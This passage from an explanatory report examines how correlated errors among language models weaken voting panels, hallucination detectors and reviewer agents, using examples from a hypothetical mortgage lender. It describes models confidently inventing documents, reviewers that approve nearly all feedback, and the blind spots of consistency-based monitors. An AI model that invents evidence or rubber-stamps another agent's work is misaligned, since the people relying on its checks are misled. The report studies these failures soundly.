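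The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs. In a simulation that allowed for some pairs being harder than others, independent judges with the same individual accuracy reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

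The judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them (90.9%), so a unanimous verdict was wrong about once in eleven cases. If the judges had been independent, it would have been wrong about once in 5,000.

One objection is that the sentence pairs are often ambiguous, so a judge that departs from the majority label may have a defensible reading. Kohli's partial answer is that the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. The 94% is more open to doubt, because the simulation treats a pair as difficult if people disagreed about it. A pair that is easy for people but hard for models would therefore count as dependence between the judges. This makes the gap between 94% and 72% better evidence of how far models fall short of independence than of how much a better way of combining their votes could recover.

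Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on three such datasets, roughly double the figure for the models. Kohli simulated the ten annotators by drawing ten labels at random from the hundred attached to each sentence pair, which imitates ten strangers. Three loan officers trained by the same manager may well be more alike. The comparison also favored the annotators because their own majority defined the right answer.

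The result held on two more sets of sentence pairs and on a test of choosing the better of two chatbot replies. In these tests, the panel was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 votes, and its best member scored 2.5 to 6.5 points higher than the panel.

### Juries, Colombian law and stock calls

Repeated answers from one model share even more of their mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) built juries by asking a single model several times, with some randomness switched on, which of two responses was better. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, the error correlation within juries was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for models from the Chinese company MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% in a jury of three and 48.2% in a jury of five. Juries that mixed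 model families also fell short of what independent voters would achieve.

The study also tests the beta-binomial model of correlated votes better than Zhang's stock calls did. Across all of Yang and colleagues' single-model juries, predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points, while the beta-binomial model's predictions were typically off by less than one.

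Lawyers and law students at a Colombian university supplied a test much closer to office work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

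At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group has the answer but voting cannot extract it. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 15 blind guesses among four options would include the right answer on 98.7% of questions. The 87% does support the worry about shared errors. The vote also did worse than the best model because it gave a model with 57.7% accuracy the same weight as one with 90.5%.

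Among the panels that mix vendors, the three models in Zhang's ledger of stock calls had the highest average error correlation, 0.96. The data cover 24 large US stocks, mostly technology companies, between February and November 2026. The correlation includes only occasions when all three models made a call, and a "hold" did not count as a call. Nearly all of these joint calls were "buy", and only 20 of Claude's 1,109 calls were "sell". But more than a quarter of DeepSeek's calls were "sell", so the models probably differed more often than the 0.96 suggests, with one calling "sell" while another made no call.

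Several of these models are a year or more old. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared newer ones with Jev, a TypeSafe model that writes no text and only gives probabilities over the permitted answers. They collected Jev's 84 most confident mistakes in grading essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, and looked at how GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had graded the same items. The three gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts. If the errors were independent, the figure would have been 50.3%, even allowing for a shared tendency to grade low.

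Some of those answers may have been wrongly counted as mistakes. Among items with several human raters, most of Jev's confident errors were on those the raters disagreed about. But the excess over 50.3% is hard to attribute to rater disagreement alone, because the excess also appears on items where the raters were unanimous.

### Where the shared mistakes come from

No study described so far changed one possible cause while holding the others fixed, so the evidence for each is circumstantial.

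One cause of shared mistakes is overlapping training data. Ghanem (2026) observes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that buying a model from a different vendor changes the vendor's own training and perhaps the earlier models it was derived from, but usually not the public text that all of them learned from. Models trained on the same text have the same gaps. One Colombian question depended on a 2024 constitutional ruling, which was too recent for most of the models to have learned about, and only one of the 15 models got it right. Similarly, in the weeks after a change in lending rules, all the agents on a lender's panel would agree with one another because they would all apply the old rule.

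Common ancestry is easier to trace. Many models are adapted from another developer's base model, and many are trained partly on another model's output, which is called distillation. In Kim and colleagues' data, two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions both got wrong. The brand name may not reveal the relationship. Perplexity's Decider, a second model in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, is adapted from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and its training code uses an OpenAI model to label synthetic examples. A panel of the Decider, a Qwen model and a GPT model therefore has fewer than three separate sources, even though the models come from three vendors.

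Still, belonging to the same model family does not account for most of the correlation. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The three most similar pairs all combined judges from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

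Another cause is that better models seem to converge. Goel and colleagues, whose work Kim and colleagues discuss, reached the same conclusion in 2025 with a different measure that corrects for accuracy. Kohli also found a hint of this, since keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families left a panel worth 1.93 votes, less than the full panel of nine judges.

It isn't clear how much of this is due to models reasoning in increasingly similar ways. Strong models err mostly on hard questions, where one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest, and this can lead them to the same mistake. Faulty answer keys also produce shared errors, because every model that finds the true answer is marked wrong in the same way. One of the ten hardest Colombian questions had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Manrique and colleagues also report that models group by ability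 and not by vendor, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. But they measured overall agreement, which counts shared correct answers, so models that are usually right would score as similar even if their errors differed.

Giving every agent on a panel the same prompt and documents adds further shared causes of error. When the agents also run on a single model, what they share appears to determine their answers almost entirely. In the study of numerical estimates, one model's repeated answers to a question varied independently around that model's average for the question. Because that average was wrong, asking again would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

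Rewording the prompt has had little effect. Kohli changed the wording, the order of the labels and the randomness setting, and the panel stayed at about 2.2 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. But all nine judges got the new prompt together, so this does not test whether giving each judge its own instructions would help. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports a test of that idea on competition mathematics, in which one model made several attempts, each with a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. This did not help. The idea might work better if the agents read different documents, which no prompt can imitate.

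The last cause is a specification that no agent questions. Knight and Leveson did not think their specification was to blame, because they had corrected the ambiguities an earlier project exposed. Ron and colleagues trace some of their programs' shared failures to an instruction about angles that programmers could read in two ways. But most of those failures came from a simpler error, in which many versions computed the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle enclosing them, which can be smaller.

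The grading study may contain an example closer to lending. Human raters placed 36% of the scores for a set of learners' essays in the top two bands, while Jev and the three text-writing judges placed at most 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch guess that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, so the models all applied the same text too strictly. However, the Decider read the same criteria and was much less strict. Suppose a lender's policy asks for "stable income" without defining it. If all four agents take that to mean a monthly salary, they will unanimously refuse self-employed applicants. The votes won't show that the policy is the problem, so a person who knows the rule's purpose has to notice it.

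### The case for voting anyway

Apart from Zhang's stock calls, none of these results shows an average correlation near 1 between models from different families. In Kohli's panel, the least similar pair of judges had a correlation of 0.16. Li and Hai's average latent correlation for open models was about 0.6, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.37 between observed errors when each model is 80% accurate.

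At Kohli's average error correlation of 0.39, three judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes, while three samples from a Qwen3 jury are equivalent to barely more than one. If three agents are each right on 80% of loan files and their errors correlate at 0.39, the beta-binomial formula predicts that their majority vote will be right on 82.6%. Independent agents would reach 89.6%, but the correlated majority still makes about one-eighth fewer errors than a single agent.

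Voting helped the coding agents much more. Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio from their 48 programs and took the majority output. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million, and trios on 131. These averages overstate the benefit of voting a little, because one bad program failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single-program average would be about 173. Still, voting is useful protection against one very bad program when nobody knows in advance which one it is, and the worst trio failed 419 times.

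Shared errors also do less damage when a question has many possible answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that if the wrong answers differ from one another, the right answer can get the most votes even when fewer than half the agents find it. This might help a panel adding up an applicant's deposits, but not one that can only approve or refuse, because all the wrong votes there go to the same answer.

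How often models make the same mistakes can vary with which models are chosen. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that panels picked for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks tested.

### Better than which member?

Much of the disagreement over panels comes from comparing them with different baselines. In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller models from different developers. According to Kohli, such panels did better than single large judges on six datasets, and the proposal became a standard argument for mixing models. Kohli found that the best judge matches or beats the panel, but sees no conflict between the two findings because Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge.

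The same votes can support either conclusion. The averages for the first two panels below come from the accuracies the studies report for each model.

| Panel | Average member | Majority vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine judges, first set of sentence pairs | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Manrique and colleagues' 15 models, Colombian law | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Zhang's three models, stock calls | 60.1% | 59.9% | not reported |

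The Colombian panel was more accurate than eleven of its fifteen members. It beat its average member by almost ten points, so using it would be better than picking one of the models at random, but it was six points less accurate than its best member, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stock panel beat neither its average member nor its best.

The fair baseline depends on whether the lender could have known which model was best. To find out, the lender needs files with known correct answers, as Kohli concedes. A general ranking may not be enough, because the best model changes with the task. Yang and colleagues found a different winner in each of three sets of comparisons. In Colombian law, though, the strong models stayed strong across most areas, so a modest test would have been enough to find a good one.

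The best-member baseline also has a small bias against panels, because when a researcher scores nine models on 1,000 items and picks the highest scorer, part of that score is luck. In Kohli's first dataset, the panel and the best judge are 0.2 points apart, which is too close to show which is better. Luck does not explain the panel's 6.5-point deficit on another of the datasets, or Gemini's lead in Colombian law, which was statistically significant against every other model.

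Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation shows the same tension between accuracy and variety. Accuracy mattered more in that market, as firms hired the most highly rated applicants when each used its vendor's newest model, even though those models resembled one another more than randomly selected models did. But variety still helped, and among the arrangements that used models, firms did worst when they all relied on a single randomly chosen one.

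A third comparison, between a panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent voters would reach, produces the largest gaps, such as 72% against 94%. It is the right test of whether different vendors supply independent judgements, and it shows that they do not. It is of little use in deciding whether to use a panel, because no lender can obtain nine independent models.

All of these baselines leave out the information in a split vote. When Kohli's judges were not unanimous, the majority was right 63.1% of the time, compared with 90.9% when they all agreed. With a single judge, there are no votes to compare. A lender whose panel is no more accurate than its best model may therefore still want the other votes, to decide which files a loan officer should read.

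## Comparing answers to find hallucinations

When a vote splits, a lender knows that the file needs attention, even though nobody yet knows which side is right. Software can produce a similar warning about a single fact by asking a language model for it several times and checking whether the answers match. Unlike many of the other detection methods in Alansari and Luqman's survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), comparing answers doesn't require a trusted source to look claims up in or labelled examples to learn from.

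### Scattered answers as a sign of guessing

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs. Nearly all the answers agree, apart from their wording, if the model has learned the fact well, but they vary widely if it is guessing.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned comparing answers into a measurement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It catches errors they call confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that irrelevant details such as the random seed can change them. In one of their examples, a model names the correct target of the drug sotorasib on some runs and a near-identical but wrong target on others.

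Their software asks the model a question ten times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model judges. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer to a question about the French capital. The software then computes the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

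Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The entropy is zero when all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 when all ten differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues' main version also weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but simply counting answers worked about as well and can be used with commercial models that return only text.

The software can group answers incorrectly. In one example, some runs dated a television launch to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. Because the year alone does not imply the full date, the software put these answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a guess.

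### Ten answers about one loan file

Suppose the lender asks its model ten times which document in Claire Hughes's file confirms her income.

| Meaning of the answer | Answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 tax return | 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| A letter from her employer | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| No document confirms it | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| **Semantic entropy** | | | **1.03** |

An entropy of 1.03 is equivalent to about 2.8 equally common answers. If the lender flags anything above 0.5, this question goes to a loan officer. A nine-to-one split between two answers has an entropy of 0.33 and would pass. The lender has to choose the cut-off by testing different values on files with known answers.

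Self-consistency means taking the most common of one model's answers as the final one. Here it would pick the tax return, which does not exist, and only the entropy would indicate a problem.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 combinations of models and question sets. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.79. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. Entropy based on wording instead of meaning scored 0.69. The two-answer check by Kalai and colleagues is a cruder form of the same idea, and it worked on Gemini 3 Pro, so the signal persists in much newer models.

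However, these tests measured what the models remembered. Farquhar and colleagues left out the passages that contained the answers, because models that could read them made too few mistakes to study. A model reviewing a loan file does have the answers in front of it, so the 0.79 may not apply to a model that misreports a document it has been given.

### When every answer repeats the invention

If all ten answers name the 2025 tax return, the semantic entropy is zero, whether or not that answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address errors a model makes consistently.

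Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The assistants gave wrong answers with at least 95% confidence 10 to 35 times as often as the same models before this training. When Huang and colleagues asked for ten new answers to the questions behind these confident errors, 68.4% of the errors came back with the identical invented name. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 before the assistant training to 0.51 after it, where 0.5 is chance.

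That last figure is hard to reconcile with the 0.79 from Farquhar and colleagues, whose models were assistants too. Huang and colleagues sampled with less randomness, which makes answers more alike, and they drew their repeated samples for questions on which the models had been nearly certain. By their counts, near-certain errors were only 5% to 16% of each assistant's mistakes, so the method can still be useful on the rest, but it can barely detect the errors that would look most convincing to a loan officer. The assistants were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the exact rates may not hold for larger ones.

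### Pooling answers from several models

Other models may not produce the same hallucination. Suppose the lender collects nine answers about Hughes's income, three from each of three models. All three answers from its own model cite the tax return. All three from the second model state that no document confirms the income. Two from the third model state the same, and one cites the bank statements. The shares are now three, five and one out of nine, which gives an entropy of 0.94, so the question is flagged. The most common answer, that no document confirms the income, is also correct.

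Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, using 15 models of 6 to 141 billion parameters. The 11 tasks covered school arithmetic, graduate science, common misconceptions and eight exam subjects such as law and virology. Each team gave about 40 answers per question, split equally among its members. For comparison, each member also gave about 40 answers per question alone, so a team could not do better merely by answering more often.

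Till and colleagues used a separate set of exams to pick out 586 teams whose members were strong and similar in ability. Of these teams, 92% were more accurate than their best member. The average gain was 1.3% of the best member's score, so a team whose best member had 80% accuracy would typically reach about 81%. The gain over the median member was 3.7%.

Detection improved more, with the teams' AUROC 1.8% higher than the best member's and 5.6% higher than the median member's. Till and colleagues also measured how accurate a team is on the questions it still answers as it declines more and more of those with the most scattered answers. This is close to what a lender does when it escalates doubtful files. On this measure, each of the 586 teams beat its best member, by 2.7% on average.

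The 586 teams are weaker evidence than 586 independent teams would be, because they all draw on the same 15 models and many share most of their members. Their results seem to contradict Kohli's finding that nine judges did no better than the best of them, but Kohli's judges were not equally good and each test was a single task. A team has more to gain over 11 tasks, because a model that leads in law may trail in chemistry. Checking mortgage files is narrow work, and Till and colleagues expect the best single model to win more often on such work.

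### What changes when the members are unequal

Without the selection for strength and similarity, the results were much worse.

| Teams | Number | More accurate than best member | Better at detection than best member | Average change in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and well matched | 586 | 92% | 92% | +1.8% |
| Strong only | 1,580 | 95% | 81% | +1.2% |
| Well matched only | 928 | 90% | 68% | +0.9% |
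| Chosen at random | 1,000 | 66% | 8% | −4.0% |

The detection scores in the table are AUROC values. Two thirds of the random teams still answered more accurately than their best member, but only 8% were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Weak members often disagree with correct answers, so the pooled answers look scattered when they should not. A lender with such a panel would send its loan officers many files that did not need review.

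However, an answer is less likely to be invented if several different models agree on it than if one model gives it forty times. One weak mixed team had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.69 for its best member alone, but on the questions with the least scatter, the team's answers were right more often. Till and colleagues found the same in most of the random teams they plotted.

Till and colleagues note that voting can also fail on a niche topic, where several models with the same wrong answer may outvote the only expert. They suggest giving more weight to models with known strengths.

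Stronger models in this pool gained more from teaming. Till and colleagues suggest this is because a strong model makes more plausible guesses and so repeats the same wrong answer more consistently. Comparing its own answers then finds fewer of its errors, which leaves more for comparison with other models to reveal. Newer models might gain less if their mistakes are becoming more alike. The pool included nothing close to the best models of 2026, so it is unclear whether the first effect still outweighs the second for them.

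### A second model for the doubtful cases only

Generating forty answers per question takes a lot of compute. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) proposes calling a second model only when the first model's answers are inconclusive.

The first model, the one under test, gives ten answers. A small program scores every pair from 0 to 1 for how far one answer implies the other. One minus the average score is the first model's inconsistency, and two thresholds divide the possible values:

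- If the inconsistency is below the lower threshold, the software accepts the answer.
- If it is above the upper threshold, the software marks the answer as a hallucination.
- If it falls in between, the second model gives ten answers of its own. The software scores these against the first model's ten and accepts the answer only if the two sets are close enough.

Xue and colleagues also tested whether making better use of the first model's own answers would make the second model unnecessary. They trained a neural network on answers already marked right or wrong, to extract as much as possible from the pairwise scores. It did barely better than the best simple measure, which suggests that comparing a model's answers with one another can yield little more information. The network improved clearly when they also gave it the scores between the two models.

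It improved even when the second model was the weaker one. A model that is right less often than the first can still help, because agreement between the two separates the first model's more reliable answers from its doubtful ones. Suppose the first model is right on 80% of questions and the second on 60%, with independent errors, and that when both are wrong, their answers match one time in ten. The models then agree on about 49% of questions. The first model is right on 98% of those, but on only 62% of the rest.

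Much of the gain from comparing answers depends on there being many possible wrong answers. If the same two models could only approve or refuse, they would agree on 56% of files, and the first model would be right on only 86% of those. The gain shrinks further if they make the same errors.

In the tests, hallucination detection improved at first and then declined as the software sent more cases to a weak second model. With a strong second model, detection kept improving.

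Calling the second model only in the uncertain middle range saves a modest share of calls, because that range is not narrow. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, calling it on every question raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10. Keeping 95% of that gain required calling it on 72% to 86.5% of questions, depending on the question set. Keeping 70% of the gain required calling it on 40% to 49%.

The design also misses hallucinations that the model repeats consistently. If the lender's model names the missing tax return ten times out of ten, its inconsistency is close to zero, and the software accepts the answer without consulting the second model, even though a second model would be most valuable in these cases. Sending the second model a random sample of the consistent answers would at least let the lender estimate how many hallucinations get through.

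*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* describes a cheaper second opinion.

In this 2026 paper, the software gives a second model the question and the first model's answer, then records how low a probability the second model assigns to the words of that answer. The second model doesn't generate any text, so the check takes one pass instead of ten new answers. It can also catch a hallucination that the first model repeats every time.

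*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five models that return only probabilities and cost 0.5% to 10% as much as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Combining them helped when they had different strengths on uncertain cases. But the models often made high-confidence errors when checking for faulty logic or failures to follow instructions. A system that used them as a cheap first stage and accepted their high-confidence judgments would let those errors through.

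### Models that invent the same things

Comparing models' answers exposes hallucinations only if the models invent different things. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early sign that they may not. In the study, one model made up a concept, in physics or law for instance, and wrote a four-option question about it with a "correct" answer. Another model then answered the question. Since the concept was made up, no answer was really right, and guessing would match the first model's choice 25% of the time. Across 13 models from four families, the answers matched 54% of the time. When the first model wrote a paragraph about its concept before writing the question, they matched 86% of the time, even though the second model never saw the paragraph.

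Part of this comes from the way models write exam questions. In the questions based on a paragraph, the "correct" option was often the longest. But always choosing the longest option would not reach 86%, and the researchers scored far below the models when they tried to guess the answers. The experiment shows that models find the same invented option plausible, but not that two models would come up with the same invention unprompted.

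Programming provides a more direct test, because software can check whether a package exists. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, on 2,794 programming tasks in Rust. Of the models' 48,494 references to packages, 22% named a package that does not exist.

Many of these names belong to real modules, which are parts of a larger library, but the models treated them as separate packages. For 55% of these module errors, more than one model made the same error, compared with 25% of the other invented names. This makes sense if models share a misunderstanding of how Rust is organised but produce different names when they make one up from nothing. A panel would expose most of the made-up names but miss many of the module errors.

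Both percentages need some caution because they count names across all tasks. Two models may have used the same false name on different tasks, where a panel would never have seen them agree. Also, five of the ten most frequent names are standard Rust terms with a stray "t" in front, such as "thashset" for HashSet. This looks like software misreading tab characters, which would affect every model's code alike and inflate the overlap.

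In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) measured how often language models hallucinated on the same questions. People marked the answers of 17 models to 827 Arabic questions. For each pair of models, the overlap was the number of questions on which both hallucinated, divided by the number on which at least one did. It was 62% for two Claude models and 70% for two Qwen models, but often below 35% for GPT-5 and another model.

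GPT-5's figures are low partly because it hallucinated much less often than the model it was compared with. It hallucinated on 25% of the questions and the Arabic model Jais on 80%, so their overlap could not exceed 31% even if Jais had failed on every question that GPT-5 did. The Claude figure is more informative. Independent errors would produce an overlap of about 21%, given how often each of the two models hallucinated, and Alansari and Luqman found three times that.

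The choice of questions raises these numbers. Alansari and Luqman selected 327 of the 827 questions because at least three of the models had hallucinated on them, and based the other 500 on the same weaknesses. The overlap also includes questions on which two models gave different false answers, and a comparison would still catch those.

Models that learned different things in training can still agree when they are given the same documents. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that when every retrieved document contained false information, models from three vendors agreed almost completely and were wrong 99% of the time.

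### Why written reasons are harder to compare

Almost all of this evidence concerns short answers. Till and colleagues treated two answers to an exam question as equal if the chosen option was the same, even if the reasoning differed. By that standard, an approval based on an invented tax return would match one based on real payslips.

Comparing the reasons themselves is harder because two sound explanations can mention different things. *HalluScan* (2026) splits each answer into claims and divides the number of claims two answers share by the total number of distinct claims they make. Suppose one refusal cites high debts, low savings and a short job history, and another cites high debts, low savings and late rent. They share two of four distinct claims, so their agreement is 0.5, even though all four may be true. Xue and colleagues kept to short answers partly because it is often unclear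 whether two long passages agree.

Farquhar and colleagues had the same difficulty with biographies, where one version might describe a person's family and the next their career. They turned each claim into questions that it would answer, had the model answer each question three more times, and computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims that GPT-4 had written about 21 people, this detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true. The method takes many calls, though. A refusal with six claims and two questions per claim would need 36 further answers.

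The wording of those questions strongly affects the answers. "Which document confirms Hughes's income?" lets the model answer that none does. "What income does Hughes's 2025 tax return show?" implies that the return exists. Even if nobody has it, every sample could copy the $92,000 from her application form, and the panel would agree unanimously on what the return shows. Models often accept false premises like this. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 17 models invented details for non-existent JavaScript packages on 94% of prompts.

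In a long explanation, one false claim can also lead to another. A model that has invented a tax return, for example, can easily go on to describe the steady earnings it shows. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked long answers from four Qwen3 models against the web. False claims that directly followed another false claim were nearly four times as common as those that began a run (10,900 against 2,858). Their semantic entropy was also 28% to 34% lower, which made them harder to detect by that measure. A lender that can check only a few claims should probably start with the earliest ones, because guesses are easier to detect there and later sentences may depend on them.

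## Having one agent check another's reasoning

A lender can identify a doubtful statement by comparing answers. A reviewer can also check the file to see whether the statement is true.

### From a paragraph of reasons to single claims

Suppose the lender's model gives these reasons for approving Claire Hughes. She earns $92,000, as her 2025 tax return confirms, and her debts of $2,300 a month are 30% of her income, below the lender's limit of 36%. These reasons are convincing when read together.

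*LLMpedia* (2026) checks encyclopedia articles written by models claim by claim, following a method that dates from 2023. One model splits the text into short claims. Each claim states one thing and names its subject, because nobody could look up a claim like "It confirms this." Software then retrieves evidence, and a model judges each claim separately against it. The model chooses from three labels, which distinguish claims the evidence contradicts from claims it never mentions.

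| Claim | What the file contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes states an income of $92,000 | The figure is on her application form | Supported |
| Her 2025 tax return confirms it | There is no tax return | Insufficient evidence |
| Her debts cost $2,300 a month | The bank statements show a further $600 car payment | Refuted |
| Her debts are 30% of her income | $2,900 out of $7,667 a month is 37.8% | Refuted |

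The lender can ask Hughes for the missing return. The car payment is more serious, because 37.8% is over the limit and the approval no longer follows from the facts. Even when every claim is true, the reviewer needs to test separately whether the conclusion follows. If the lender also requires two years in the same job and the model's reasons never mention employment, the reviewer has no claim to refute. It will notice the gap only if it goes through the lender's rules as well as the model's sentences.

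The reviewer then accepts the decision, corrects it or returns it to the first agent. It is unclear how freely the reviewer should be allowed to overrule the first agent. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) used 96 spatial planning tasks to compare a reviewer that could change proposals freely with one that needed evidence to do so. Requiring evidence raised the share of optimal answers by 6.3 percentage points with one small model, Qwen3-8B, and lowered it by 2.1 points with another, Mistral Small 24B.

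A simple safeguard is to require a word-for-word quote for each claim. An ordinary program can check that the quote exists, but not that it supports the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to back clinical claims with quotes from guidelines, and the quotes often covered only part of a claim. For 94% of 2,607 such claims, another model found a passage for the missing part in text the first model had already read. A reviewer should therefore search the whole file before rejecting a claim with a weak quote.

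Reviewers also misread evidence. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) categorized the errors of a small claim-checking model. The model sometimes accepted a claim because it shared words with the document. In the Hughes file, a reviewer making this error might mistake a deposit labelled "2025 tax refund" for the tax return. The model also failed to combine facts from different sentences and rejected some claims because the document did not spell out every detail.

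### With or without the first verdict

A reviewing agent can use the first agent's recommendation to see what to look for, but the recommendation may also sway it. A lender can get an independent view as well by having the reviewer decide from the file first, and read the first agent's reasons only after the software has recorded that decision. If the reviewer then switches from refusal to approval, a loan officer can check whether a document or merely the wording of the reasons changed the result.

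Researchers have trouble measuring how much a verdict alone influences the agent checking it. In *Who Should Verify?* (2026), four models independently answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions and then reviewed one another's answers, producing 24,000 reviews. But the reviewers also saw a short justification with each answer, so a difference between answering and reviewing cannot be attributed to seeing the answer alone.

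Having a model review its own draft in the same conversation that produced it is probably the worst option. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that corrected themselves without outside feedback became less accurate. A different model can find errors that the first would miss, although a 2026 result cited in *Beyond fabrication* (2026) suggests that the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence.

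### The arithmetic of catching faults

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of faulty decisions it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound decisions it flags. If 100 of every 1,000 decisions rest on an unsupported reason and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the reviewer will wrongly flag about 45 of the 900 sound decisions.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Catch rate 25% | Catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
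| Faulty decisions caught | 25 | 90 |
| Faulty decisions left | 75 (7.5%) | 10 (1%) |
| Sound decisions flagged | 45 (4.5%) | 45 (4.5%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 36% | 67% |

If b is the share of decisions that are faulty, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then b(1−c) of all decisions stay faulty and the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{bc}{bc+(1-b)f}$$

The share of flags that are correct falls as faults become rarer. With 20 faulty decisions in 1,000, the better reviewer catches 18 and flags 49 sound ones, so 27% of its flags are correct. A loan officer who finds that nearly three in four flags are mistaken may well stop reading them carefully.

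A false alarm also becomes more likely as an explanation includes more claims. If a reviewer wrongly flags 5% of sound claims and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one claim in about 26% of sound explanations with six claims. A lender comparing products should ask whether a quoted false-alarm rate is per claim or per decision.

All these figures assume that somebody repairs every fault the reviewer finds.

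### Two early tests

Kwartler, Berman and Aqrawi (2024), in *Good Parenting is all you need*, asked seven models to write a blog post about a fictional Danish artist called Flipfloppidy. Each model then reviewed posts by all seven, and the model that wrote the post could then revise it. Across 4,900 runs, the stronger models nearly always recognized that the artist was made up. Llama 3 70B did so 98% of the time and corrected its own post after criticism 86% of the time, compared with 55% and 46% for Mixtral.

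The test used one prompt, and any post about the invented artist was false. A reviewer that objected to everything would therefore have scored 100%, and the results don't show how often reviewers would object to accurate posts. Some corrections were also odd. In one, GPT-4o replaced the invented artist, Flipfloppidy, with Asger Jorn, a real Danish artist. A lender's model might likewise replace an invented tax return with a real document that proves something else.

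*Hallucination Mitigation Using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) gives corrected results for a pipeline first published in January 2025. The pipeline used 310 prompts written to make a model invent facts about places such as the lost Library of Avencord. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each prompt with instructions never to add a disclaimer. Two GPT-4o reviewers then rewrote the answer with instructions to add disclaimers, and another GPT-4o agent scored all the versions.

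A lower score counted as an improvement, and the score fell when a text had more disclaimers or fewer factual-sounding claims. It fell on 302 of the 310 prompts. This mostly shows that the reviewers followed their instructions, since the score did not measure whether claims matched a source. The paper's first version also reported changes of 826% and 2,737%. Gosmar and Dahl corrected a sign error in the formula and then withdrew these percentages because the starting score was almost zero.

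### Reviewers that approve almost everything

A study from the National University of Singapore was much less encouraging. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had all 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

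Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of how well a judge catches invalid feedback, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of the valid items and catches 25% of the invalid ones is right 90.7% of the time, while a judge that approves everything without reading it would be right 92.5% of the time.

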